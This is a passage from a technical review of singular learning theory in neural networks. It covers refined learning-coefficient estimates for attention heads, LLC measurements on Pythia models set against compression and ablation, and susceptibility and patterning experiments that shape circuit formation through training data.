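Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measured parts of a network separately. They let one component V vary, such as an attention head, and fix all the other weights at their trained values. They can also replace the training data with another distribution q′. Let vol(t) be the volume of settings of V, near the trained one, whose loss on q′ is within t of the trained loss. The refined LLC is

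λ(V, q′) = −lim log₂ [vol(t/2) / vol(t)] as t → 0.

Like λ, this is the number of extra bits needed each time the tolerance halves. They estimate it by running SGLD on only the weights in V and calculating the loss on q′.

The refined LLCs of the parts don't necessarily add up to the LLC of the whole. For the loss a²b² at the origin, λ is 1/2, but changing only a or only b doesn't change the loss, so both refined values are 0. For the loss (a + b)², λ and both refined values are 1/2. A head's refined LLC is therefore not its share of the network's complexity. The definition also requires the trained head to be a local minimum of the loss on q′, and there is little reason to expect this if q′ differs from the training data.

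Wang and colleagues applied the measure to the same language model, which has eight heads in each layer. The heads' curves were similar early in training and then separated. A standard clustering algorithm divided the curves into groups that closely matched four types of head: two previous-token heads, one current-token head, two induction heads and eleven "multigram" heads, which help to predict common combinations of tokens.

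They identified these types without the LLC. They recognised the previous-token, current-token and induction heads by their attention patterns. To see what each head did, they replaced its output with its average value (mean ablation) and collected the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most. A program sorted these tokens by pattern, such as repeated sequences, matching brackets or common phrases. The most frequent pattern determined the label, even if it covered only about 30 per cent of the tokens, and they inspected the rest by hand.

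The match between clusters and head types is less independent than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye. They did so because the usual statistical scores were of little help with only eight curves per layer. The team also trained three more networks, and the clusters from the first network mostly sorted the new heads correctly, though in one run a previous-token head landed in the current-token group. Some of these runs had no LM3 stage, although Hoogland and colleagues had found it in all five of theirs.

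At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same refined LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on computer code. This led Wang and colleagues to a more specific prediction, that the head with the higher value had specialised in patterns common in code. In the examples they inspected, removing it most harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters, as expected.

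Wang and colleagues also used the predictions of a one-layer transformer in place of real text, to isolate the simple combinations that such a model can learn. On this data, the refined LLCs of the multigram heads in the first layer began to fall during LM3. From this fall, they proposed that these heads were giving up simple combinations and starting to support heads in the second layer. To test this, they blocked the first-layer multigram heads' contribution to one second-layer head that matches brackets. This raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at the stage of training when they expected the change of role, which supported their hypothesis.

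Simpler measures give much of the same information. At the end of training, refined LLC ranked the heads very similarly to resampling ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on another text. The ranking by Hessian trace was also similar to the refined LLC ranking. Some agreement with the trace is expected, as in the grokking runs, because at the settings used (nβ = 30 and γ = 200) the estimate mainly reflects curvature in directions where the curvature is well below 6.7.

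Ablation takes less compute than estimating the refined LLC, and it was better at picking out an unusual first-layer head that attended to spaces early in training. The refined LLC distinguished one induction head and the current-token head more clearly. Wang and colleagues believe that the refined LLC estimates rank heads correctly even if their values are wrong, but nobody knows the true value for any of these heads.

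### A general solution that gives way to memorising

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, applied the free energy formula to a particular transition. They trained transformers on in-context linear regression, but drew the linear functions, or tasks, from a fixed list of M. A network can solve this problem in two ways. It can use ridge regression, which fits a linear function to the examples in the sequence while penalising large coefficients, and which works for new tasks too. Or it can memorise the list and average the M tasks, giving each a weight proportional to

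exp(−squared error on the examples / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Memorising gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution for every finite M, but its advantage shrinks as M grows.

The main networks had 2.65 million parameters and trained for 150,000 steps. Those trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorising solution, while those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first moved towards ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their loss on new tasks fell and later rose.

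The free energy formula gives a possible reason. Ridge regression has the higher loss, but if it also has the lower λ, the posterior should favour it until

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in loss).

More tasks should make the memorising solution more complex and reduce its advantage in loss, and both changes delay the switch. As expected, the networks' loss on new tasks reached its minimum later when there were more tasks, at step 2,570 with 16 tasks, step 3,180 with 32 and step 14,700 with 128.

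Carroll and colleagues then estimated the LLC of the fully trained networks. Among those that memorised, the estimate rose with the number of tasks, M, and passed the value for ridge regression at about the M where the temporary ridge phase first appeared. This also fits the formula, because below that M the memorising solution has both a lower loss and a lower λ, so networks should develop it from the start. But above 32 tasks the estimate unexpectedly stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may have approximated the memorising solution incompletely.

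Carroll and colleagues used the formula only to predict directions of change, but their results could also be used to test its numerical predictions. If n is the number of training sequences seen so far, at 1,024 per step, then n / log n at the turning point grows by a factor of about 4.2 between 32 and 128 tasks. The LLC estimates are roughly constant over this range, so the difference in loss between the two ideal solutions should shrink by about the same factor. Carroll and colleagues calculated both losses for each number of tasks M, so this check would need no new training. However, it would ignore the smaller terms in the free energy, and nothing in the theory justifies using the number of training sequences as n.

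The LLC evidence for their explanation is mostly indirect. They took the value for ridge regression from networks trained on many more tasks, although λ depends on the data. The sampler had also not fully converged for the final networks trained on few tasks, which represent memorising. When they tracked the estimate through training, it jumped near the turning point for some of the smaller intermediate values of M, as expected. For the larger intermediate values, the jump was weak or absent, perhaps because a general decline in the estimate late in training obscured it.

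The formula also implies that the networks should eventually memorise the tasks for every finite M, since memorising always has the lower loss. However, above the threshold they never stopped using ridge regression. They may have lacked the capacity to memorise so many tasks, needed longer training, or lost the ability to reorganise. Gradient descent may also not follow the Bayesian tradeoff here. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which suggests that capacity has some influence, but Carroll and colleagues reached no firm conclusion.

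### Training settings in an image classifier

Lau and colleagues asked whether common training settings favour simpler networks. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each went with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so differences in loss are unlikely to explain the pattern.

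A training setting such as a higher learning rate could improve accuracy and lower the LLC estimate through separate mechanisms. Comparing many runs with identical settings would be more informative, because it could test whether runs with lower estimates also have higher accuracy. The pattern may also not be general, since learning rate and batch size made no clear difference to the final estimates in the heat equation study.

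The size of the weights is another possible explanation. A standard ResNet18 normalises the output of each convolution, so doubling a convolution's weights leaves the function and λ unchanged. But it also divides the loss's curvature in those weights by four, which can lower an estimate made with a fixed localization strength. Under plain gradient descent, each step is perpendicular to the vector of these weights and can only lengthen it, and a higher learning rate tends to lengthen it more. A higher learning rate could therefore lower the estimate without making the network simpler.

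Another result from Lau and colleagues suggests that this is not the whole explanation. A stronger L2 penalty, which shrinks the weights, also went with a lower LLC estimate, although smaller weights alone would raise it.

One could test for this effect directly by rescaling the normalised weights to a common length before sampling. A similar test is possible in transformers, where doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights leaves its attention pattern unchanged. Hoogland and colleagues plotted the overall size of the weights beside their LLC curves but did not correct the estimates for it.

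## Measurements on pretrained language models

Two studies have tested LLC estimates on Pythia, a family of pretrained language models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. One compares LLC estimates with how much compression each model tolerates. The other compares the geometry of single components with their causal roles in a circuit.

### The learning coefficient as a description length

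The minimum description length principle links λ to compression. Under this principle, a model is better if it lets someone transmit data in fewer bits. In a two-part code, the sender first describes a probability distribution p and then sends the data in a code designed for p. An outcome x takes log₂ 1/p(x) bits, so more probable outcomes get shorter codes. A more precise description of p takes more bits but saves bits on the data. The redundancy R_n is how much longer the message is than it would be if the sender and receiver already knew the true distribution.

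Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove that some two-part code achieves

R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder.

These are the same complexity terms as in the free energy formula. In the proof, the sender and receiver agree beforehand on a finite list of distributions, spaced so that every distribution in the model lies within a small divergence ε of one on the list. The codeword for a listed distribution has length

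log (total parameter volume / volume of parameters within ε of that distribution),

so distributions that many parameter settings produce get short codewords. The sender transmits the codeword for the listed distribution closest to the best fit. A smaller ε brings that distribution closer to the truth but lengthens its codeword, and making ε proportional to 1/n balances the two costs. By the volume law, the codeword is then about λ log n long.

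With a million examples, the leading term is about 10,000 bits for a regular model with 1,000 parameters and about 1,000 bits for a singular model of the same size with λ = 50.

The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution, that every outcome has at least some fixed positive probability, and that the examples are independent. Tokens in a text are not independent, so Urdshals and colleagues treat each full context window as one example, but they still call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. The code also relies on parameter volumes that nobody can compute for a language model, so the theorem does not give a usable compressor.

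*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) connects volume with description length without taking ε to zero. A sender describes the network to a receiver by picking and sending a random parameter setting from a neighbourhood in which all networks perform similarly. The receiver can recover the random bits used to pick it, so those bits do not count towards the description length. If the prior is uniform, the description length is the logarithm of the ratio of the total volume to the neighbourhood's volume. It depends on the volume at one tolerance, not on the exponent λ.

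### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues measured compressibility mainly by quantization, which restricts each weight to a small set of values. They clipped every weight to a range from −m to m, rounded it to the nearest of several evenly spaced values, and chose m to keep the loss as low as possible. A larger number of intervals, n_q, makes the spacing finer. The critical n_q is the smallest one that raises the loss by no more than 0.5 nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms. A model with a higher critical n_q is less compressible. The tolerance is generous, since a rise of 0.5 nats lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by 39 per cent.

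They tested models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They estimated the LLC with preconditioned SGLD, using nβ = 30, γ = 300 and four chains of 100 or 200 steps. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU.

Within each model, the critical n_q rose with the LLC estimate. The relationship was close to linear over long stretches of training, with R² of at least 0.98, but the fits leave out some checkpoints, so this figure describes only the stretches that looked linear. The linear fits were worse when the team set m to the largest weight instead of choosing it to minimise the loss.

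The relation was looser for factorization, in which the team replaced some weight matrices with products of thinner ones by dropping the smallest singular values. The critical compression fraction is the share of parameters that remains when the loss has risen by 0.5 nats. It mostly increased with the LLC estimate, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter model it levelled off late in training. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that a 0.5-nat tolerance may not suit this model, because its late loss curves bend sharply at a rise of 1 to 1.5 nats.

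They also added random noise to the weights. When the noise was proportional to each weight, models with higher LLC estimates tolerated less of it, as expected. When every weight received the same amount, there was no simple pattern, probably because weights change size during training. Removing attention heads gave curves too irregular to compare with the LLC.

Training time could account for much of the agreement. The critical n_q rises during training, as does the LLC estimate in most of the models, and Urdshals and colleagues report that their curves look similar when plotted against training step. Any two quantities that rise smoothly during a run will be correlated. A more demanding test would compare networks with the same architecture, training time and loss but different LLC estimates.

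The theory also does not predict the line they found. They argue informally that the number of bits needed per weight should be

b = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε),

where d is the number of parameters and b is log₂ n_q. This makes the logarithm of n_q linear in λ, but they plotted n_q itself. At ε = 0.5 the formula gives λ/d bits, which is at most half a bit because λ is at most d/2. Even if one adds a constant, the slope is far too small. Raising n_q by 10 per cent takes 0.14 bits, so in a model with a billion parameters λ would have to rise by about 140 million. The LLC estimates were in the hundreds.

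The argument wrongly assumes that rounding is harmless if a grid cell has no more volume than the low-loss region. Such a cell can still extend outside the region. For example, if the loss is w₁² and a second weight is unused, then λ = 1/2. With a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, the volume condition allows a grid spacing of 0.1. Rounding can then move w₁ by 0.05, which raises the loss by 0.0025, or 25 times the tolerance. An evenly spaced grid cannot use fewer bits for the unused weight and more for w₁.

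Ordinary curvature gives a simpler explanation for the relation. On a quadratic loss, rounding with spacing h raises the loss by about h²/24 times the sum of the curvatures. The critical n_q is therefore proportional to the range of the weights times the square root of that sum. The LLC estimate also depends on this sum when most of the curvatures are well below γ/(nβ), which is 10 here. Both quantities can then rise together even if the loss has no singularities, although this argument does not imply an exact straight line either.

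### What an estimate in the hundreds implies

Urdshals and colleagues warn that their estimates may be systematically biased. They consider values in the hundreds unrealistic for models with millions to billions of parameters. They add that nobody fully understands the effect of the inverse temperature β, and that β = 1/log n did not give them stable estimates. They therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model, estimated with the same settings, assuming that any bias stays similar during training.

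The large estimates show that the sampler did not stay close to the trained model's behaviour. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, so an estimate of 100 with nβ = 30 means that the sampled models' loss was on average 3.3 nats higher than the trained model's. They gave the correct next token about 1/28 of the probability that the trained model gave it, as a geometric mean. A model that guesses uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats, so an estimate of 200 or more would mean that the sampled models were close to guessing uniformly.

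Urdshals and colleagues present the link with compressibility as an independent check on LLC estimates at this scale. The link shows that the estimates reflect something real about the networks, but it is weak evidence that either quantization or SGLD measures λ. Both methods disturb the weights and record the rise in loss, so a correlation between their results is not surprising.

### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

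In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (November 2026) compared the geometry of a pretrained model's components with causal evidence about what they do. They tested whether Pythia-1B predicted the right closing bracket for strings of nested brackets of up to four types. The final model was right 59.5 per cent of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are often legal continuations. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first in 86 per cent of cases.

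The model has 144 components: 128 attention heads and 16 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's representation separately. To find the circuit, the team set each component's output to zero (zero-ablation) and then restored components one by one until most of the model's ability returned. They used other standard tests to assign 26 components to five stages: encoding the tokens, tracking the open brackets, identifying the required bracket type, converting it to a closing bracket and shaping the final prediction.

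To check this account, they removed the directions that represent the open brackets from the components' outputs. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, but it stayed near 60 per cent when they removed the same number of random directions instead. The team found the circuit without using the LLC, so it can serve as an independent standard for comparison.

### Splitting the estimate into a Fisher part and a quartic part

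For each component, Ji and colleagues measured how much the model's predictions change when that component's weights change. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions as the loss, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. Furman and Lau's relabelled data had the same effect.

Suppose one shifts the weights by r times a random Gaussian vector, measuring each weight in units of the typical weight in its matrix. Averaged over random directions, the loss rises by

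r²A + r⁴B + smaller terms.

Here A is half the trace of the Fisher information matrix and measures ordinary curvature, while B averages the fourth-order terms. The odd powers cancel because opposite shifts are equally likely. If nβ is low enough that the samples still follow the Gaussian pull, the LLC estimate is about

nβr²A + nβr⁴B, with r² = 1/γ.

The first term is the Fisher part and the second is the quartic part. Their relative size depends on how far the samples spread. For the loss w²/2 + w⁴, A is 1/2 and B is 3, so the quartic part is 6 per cent of the Fisher part at r = 0.1 and six times as large as the Fisher part at r = 1.

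To measure B, Ji and colleagues took the average loss at distance r and subtracted four times the average at r/2, which cancels the quadratic term exactly. For higher values of nβ, they used the quadratic formula for the LLC estimate, with the Fisher matrix's estimated eigenvalues as the curvatures. They did this for all 144 components at all 154 released checkpoints.

They also defined a region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. Among other limits, the divergence must stay below 0.02 nats and accuracy must change by no more than two percentage points. Inside this region the loss was almost purely quadratic. At r = 0.025, the median difference from the Fisher approximation was 0.04 per cent. The quartic correction was 0.032 per cent of the estimate at the highest inverse temperature at which they measured it.

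This does not prove that the loss has no singularities. The coefficient B combines fourth-order terms from all directions, including steep ones, so it does not isolate degenerate directions. A direction in which the loss is cw⁴ contributes 1/4 to λ, but the estimate reflects this only if nβc is well above γ². With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, c must be well above 3,000. At c = 1, the direction would contribute only about 0.001 to the estimate even with a perfect sampler, so it would look unused.

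### A count that does not level off

As nβ increases, the quadratic formula gradually changes from a sum of curvatures to a count of the directions with curvature well above γ/(nβ), each of which contributes almost 1/2. If some eigenvalues were large and the rest were near zero, the total would level off once the count included the large ones, and its value there would be a natural candidate for λ.

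Ji and colleagues found that the count did not plateau as nβ/γ increased. With weights measured in units of their typical size, the count grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in nβ/γ, until nβ/γ reached one million. The next two tenfold increases multiplied the count by 6.7 and 8.4. The Fisher eigenvalues have no gap between the directions the data constrain and those they leave free, so the estimate depends on the nβ/γ at which one stops.

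In principle, the count must level off at half the rank of the Fisher matrix. Ji and colleagues prove that this limit equals the component's true coefficient if the derivative of the model's responses has constant rank nearby. Even then, the count would reach the limit only by including directions with curvatures around a billionth, which have almost no effect on the predictions.

Using several temperatures does not remove this difficulty. Ferry and colleagues estimate λ as the slope of the average of nL_n against 1/β. Because the effective coefficient can change with temperature, they fit a curve to the averages at several temperatures and take its slope at β = 1/log n. This method does not require the loss at w*, which helps when w* is not an exact minimum. But on a quadratic loss with a fixed Gaussian pull, the slope is half the sum over directions of (nβμ/(nβμ + γ))², where μ is the curvature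 in each direction. Shallow directions then count for even less than in the usual estimate, and if there is no gap in the curvatures, the slope also depends on the temperature.

### Geometry and causal effects during training

If a component takes on more of a computation, removing it should do more damage and its weights should have less freedom. Ji and colleagues tested this by correlating changes in each component's geometry between consecutive checkpoints with changes in the effect of zero-ablating it. They controlled for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The table gives the median correlation for three measures. "Output curvature" is the curvature of the loss as the component's whole output is scaled, and "large-nβ count" is the quadratic estimate at nβ/γ = 1,000,000.

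| Measure of geometry | With the component's own ablation effect | With the median effect over all components | With a random other component's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Large-nβ count | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Output curvature | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The correlation for the Fisher trace was positive in 97 per cent of components. However, the model-wide trend in ablation effects predicted changes in a component's Fisher trace almost as well as the component's own ablation effect did. Some information is specific to the component, since its own effect gave a higher correlation than the typical mismatched pairing in 82 per cent of cases. But a rise in one component's Fisher trace is weak evidence that this component has changed rather than the model as a whole.

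The output curvature is specific to each component, but its correlation of 0.97 with ablation is expected, because zero-ablation scales the component's output to zero and so both measures change the component in the same direction. When output curvature was included in the controls, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining correlation with ablation.

The large-nβ count is the closest of the three to the LLC. Its correlation with changes in the ablation effect was only 0.09 for the 26 components in the circuit, compared with 0.47 for the other 118. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component's effect grows mainly along directions that the data already constrain.

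In general, a component can become far more important without any change in its λ. Suppose an output is sθ plus noise of variance 1, and the trained value of θ is 1. Then λ is 1/2 for every positive s, but setting θ to zero changes the predictions by s²/2, which can be very small or very large depending on s.

At the final checkpoint, the team sampled the localized posterior with a method that, unlike SGLD, corrects for finite steps. The ranking of the 144 components by estimated LLC had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by zero-ablation and 0.997 with their ranking by Fisher trace. The agreement with zero-ablation is therefore also a result about curvature.

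On brackets in natural text, the correlation with ablation fell to 0.16, and among attention heads alone it was −0.18. Part of the drop could be due to chance, because there were only 177 closing brackets to score, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings. The team had also identified the circuit using only artificial strings.

Shifting every weight by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to the typical weight, also changed the correlations, to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The true λ does not depend on this choice, so the difference shows how far these estimates are from being invariant.

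Measuring components separately can also miss their joint effects. The eight heads in the first layer have overlapping functions, so removing one has little effect but removing all eight has a large one. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71) but not with changes in the effect of removing them together (0.03). For 43 pairs of circuit components, Ji and colleagues also measured how changing one alters the model's response to the other. This interaction correlated weakly with the extra effect of removing both (0.14 to 0.16, compared with 0.05 for control pairs).

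### How far the sampler moves the weights

Ji and colleagues also ran the plain SGLD estimator of Lau and colleagues on sets of a million or more weights, from single heads to the full model, and recorded where the samples went. They ran 48 chains for each setting. The table gives the median shift of the weights relative to their typical size, the number of chains that ended inside the region of preserved predictions, and the sampled loss for the full model at the final checkpoint. The trained model's loss is 1.38.

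| Sampler settings | Shift relative to typical weight | Chains inside the region | Full-model loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ from 0.012 to 0.1, nβ = 1.77 | 4.76 | 0 | 10.56 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, step 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 | 0.81 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, step 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 | 3.42 |
| γ = 1,000,000, step 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 48 | 1.41 |

The team used the settings in the first row for its own survey of all checkpoints. With those settings, the full model's loss ended close to that of uniform guessing. In the second row, the loss fell below its starting value because the gradient steps trained the model further on the 128 test strings. Most of the LLC estimates at γ = 100 were therefore negative.

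Stronger localization does not solve the problem. Keeping the shift to 5 per cent of a typical weight requires a γ of about 700,000, at which the gradient of the loss has almost no influence and the samples follow the Gaussian pull. Ji and colleagues therefore impose the region directly on their samples instead of relying on the sampler to stay inside it.

Samples from far outside the region can still contain useful information. In the survey of all checkpoints, the SGLD estimates tracked the development of one internal feature, the distance to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, better than any local measure did (correlation 0.46 after controls). However, changes between neighbouring checkpoints showed almost no correlation (0.02), so the estimates tracked the feature's overall trend but not the timing of its changes. The quartic coefficient B tracked the SGLD estimates (correlation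 0.50), while the Fisher trace did not. But B changes in nearly the same way in every component, so it does not identify which components perform the task.

### Singularities, curvature or the sampler's range

The Pythia-1B results do not directly refute the compression study. Ji and colleagues tested plain SGLD at γ = 100 on bracket strings. Urdshals and colleagues used preconditioned steps at γ = 300 on general text, and their estimates were positive and mostly rose smoothly.

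The concern about range still applies. The figures for strong localization imply that a typical weight in Pythia-1B has a magnitude of about 0.024. A Gaussian pull with γ = 300 allows a standard deviation of 0.058, about 2.4 times that size. Preconditioning changes how quickly each weight moves, but the loss rose by several nats in the compression study, which shows that the samples there also left the region in which the model behaves as trained. Estimates from such samples depend on how the loss behaves far from the trained weights, which neither λ nor the local Fisher matrix determines.

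A wide range can also make the LLC estimate rise during training simply because the trained model's loss falls. This happens if the sampled models have about the same high loss at every checkpoint. Over all Pythia-1B checkpoints, the full-model SGLD estimates had a correlation of about 0.99 with the negative of the trained model's loss. The assumption of a constant sampled loss fitted the estimates much less well after step 2,000, where the compression study begins, so this effect cannot fully explain the estimates there.

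The evidence suggests that estimates for single components reflect ordinary curvature within the region where predictions are preserved. Estimates for whole Pythia models reflect some mixture of curvature and the sampler's range, and neither study separates the two. Neither study detects a contribution from singularities. The same uncertainty affects experiments that apply related sampling methods to a 9-billion-parameter reward model.

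Whether measured curvature rises or falls during training can depend on the units. Between steps 2,000 and 8,000, the value of A for the third layer's MLP fell from 0.34 to 0.20 when Ji and colleagues fixed the units at the final weight sizes, but rose from 0.05 to 0.12 when they used the weight sizes at each checkpoint. Quantization depends on the current range of the weights, so growing weights could reduce compressibility even while curvature in fixed units falls.

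One could test these explanations by repeating the compression study and recording each sample's loss and distance from the trained model. Calculating the Fisher approximation for the same samples would show how much of each LLC estimate comes from curvature. Repeating this at several values of nβ and γ would show whether the relation with n_q holds when the samples stay close to the trained model.

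Nobody appears to have published a reply to the Pythia-1B study or an independent replication of it by early December 2026. Ji and colleagues repeated the measurements for 33 components on new bracket strings and found nearly the same Fisher trajectories. The correlation between changes in Fisher trace and changes in ablation effect was 0.55 on both sets of strings. The particular strings therefore don't explain the results, but all the measurements come from one training run of one model.

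## Tests that change the training data

Most of the evidence from trained language models is correlational. Retraining a network on altered data is a stronger test, because researchers must predict the effect of the alteration beforehand and can compare networks that differ only in their data. This comparison rules out the possibility that two quantities correlate only because both change during training.

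A successful intervention supports the theory only if simpler reasoning would not have predicted the same outcome. For example, removing all French text from the training data would stop a model from learning French, but we can predict that without knowing anything about the geometry of its loss.

### How a posterior average responds to the data

These tests use susceptibilities, which Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted from physics to neural networks in *Structural Inference*. A susceptibility measures how much a posterior average would change if the training data changed slightly.

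Suppose we replace a small share h of the training data, which has distribution q, with data from another distribution q′. The population loss at weights w then changes by hΔL(w), where ΔL(w) is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. Let φ(w) be an observable, meaning any quantity that depends on the weights, such as the loss on a benchmark. The susceptibility χ is the derivative of the posterior average of φ with respect to h, evaluated at h = 0 and divided by nβ.

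One can calculate χ without retraining. The new data multiply the posterior weight of each w by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), which is about 1 − nβhΔL(w) when h is small. After renormalisation, the average of φ has changed by

−nβh × [average of φΔL − (average of φ)(average of ΔL)].

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of φ and ΔL, so

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

For example, in the regular model y = wx + noise, with noise variance 1, true w equal to 0 and the average of x² equal to 1, the excess loss is w²/2. With a = nβ and a flat prior, the posterior for w is a Gaussian with variance 1/a. Giving more weight to one example (x, y) makes ΔL equal to −xyw + (x² − 1)w²/2, plus a constant. The susceptibility of w is then xy/a, so a shift of size h moves the average of w by hxy. For x = 1 and y = 2 this is 2h, which is exactly the best slope for the mixed data. The susceptibility of the excess loss is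 (1 − x²)/(2a²), which is −4/a² when x = 3.

In a network, researchers run SGLD around the trained weights, record φ and the loss on each example at every sample, and calculate the covariance between φ and each example's loss. One set of samples gives the response to every example. To study a single component, Baker and colleagues sample only its weights, as for the refined LLC, and use the excess loss as φ. Each component needs its own sampling run, which they consider the main obstacle to studying larger models.

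*Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) uses a simulated magnet to show why such covariances can reveal hidden structure. The magnet is a grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. A wall separates two of its three regions. The covariance between a spin and the total magnetisation of its own region was about 25 to 41, while across the wall it was about 0 to 1. Someone who saw only the covariances could infer where the wall was. In a neural network, training examples correspond to the spins and components correspond to the regions.

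### Finding circuits and patterns from responses

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the two-layer, 3-million-parameter language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. They calculated the susceptibility of each of its 16 attention heads to 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They then analyzed each layer separately using principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation.

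The first pattern was nearly the same in all heads and mainly separated the ends of words from their beginnings. It explained 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. The second pattern explained only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined. This match is informative because researchers had already found the circuit by other methods. Some split into positive and negative heads was inevitable, because each later pattern must be orthogonal to the nearly uniform first one.

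The susceptibilities had almost no correlation with per-token loss or the effect of ablation, so they did not duplicate those measurements. A third pattern partly matched the heads that handle closing brackets, but less clearly.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues scaled this up in *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026). They sampled 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 datasets, and calculated the susceptibility of each attention head in Pythia-14M to each token. This gave every token a list of numbers, one per head. They then linked tokens with similar lists and searched for groups with many links inside the group and few to other tokens.

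This gave 510 clusters. Some contain a single token used in one way, such as the opening bracket after a function name. Others contain different tokens with the same role, such as "thus" and "therefore". The asterisk appears in separate clusters for multiplication and text formatting, so the clusters reflect context as well as the token.

Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features found by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into simpler parts. Half of the clusters matched a feature from autoencoders trained on a different model, Pythia-70M. The clusters also remained coherent when the team measured them in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Both results suggest that the clusters reflect real patterns in text, but neither check changed the training data or tested whether a cluster corresponds to a mechanism in the network.

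Their theoretical explanation uses Chen and Murfet's modes. A token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the network's responses to the modes that make the token likely, so tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities. The weighted sum follows from the linearity of covariance and does not require a singular model. Nobody can calculate the modes of real text exactly, so the link between particular clusters and particular modes remains a hypothesis.

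*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss with regret and argues that, in a simple gridworld, susceptibilities reveal changes inside the agent that its policy does not show.

### Strengthening or removing a circuit

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use the relation in reverse. With several observables and many training examples, the susceptibilities form a matrix χ. Apart from a constant factor, a small change dh in the weights of the examples changes the posterior averages by

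dμ = χ dh.

Patterning is a method for choosing a change in the training data, dh, to produce a desired change dμ. It sets dh = χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. If the response is linear, this is the smallest change in the data that has the desired effect.

The first experiment targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. The equation implies reweighting tokens according to the second pattern that Baker and colleagues found, so Wang and Murfet selected tokens with strongly negative values on this pattern, many of them in repeated sequences. They multiplied the training loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models from scratch for each multiplier.

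Induction heads almost never formed with a multiplier of 0, and they formed earlier than usual with multipliers of 2 and 4. Models trained on unmodified data typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three. All these changes were in the predicted direction.

The prediction is not very surprising, however, because a network that gets no reward for predicting repeated sequences is unlikely to develop induction heads. A useful control would select repeated sequences by simple text matching and give them the same multipliers. The experiment also tests only the direction of the effect, because Wang and Murfet chose the multipliers by hand and did not predict its size.

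### Choosing between two algorithms

The second experiment in *Patterning* relies more on singular learning theory. Small transformers learn to decide whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training data exclude sequences that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, such as "))((". A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only counting the brackets. Testing a network on the excluded sequences shows which rule it has learned, because a network that only counts will wrongly accept them.

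Both solutions have the same training loss, so the free energy formula favours the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other. If the two solutions' susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equally large, the patterning equation weights each example in proportion to the difference between its two susceptibilities.

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and found two useful types of example. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and were expected to raise the LLC of the nesting solution. "Almost equal" sequences have two extra brackets of one kind and spend much of their length with more closing than opening brackets. These were expected to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Wang and Murfet generated more sequences of each type, added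 them to the training data and trained 100 models on each dataset.

| Training data | Predicted change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on excluded sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Rises for nesting | Rises for nesting, hardly changes for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Rises for counting | Falls for both, and more for nesting | 0.497 |

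The retrained models shifted towards the intended rule in both cases, and with the "almost nested" data all 100 learned to count. But the LLC changed as predicted in only one case. With the "almost equal" data, the difference between the two LLCs moved in the predicted direction, but not for the predicted reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a linear approximation.

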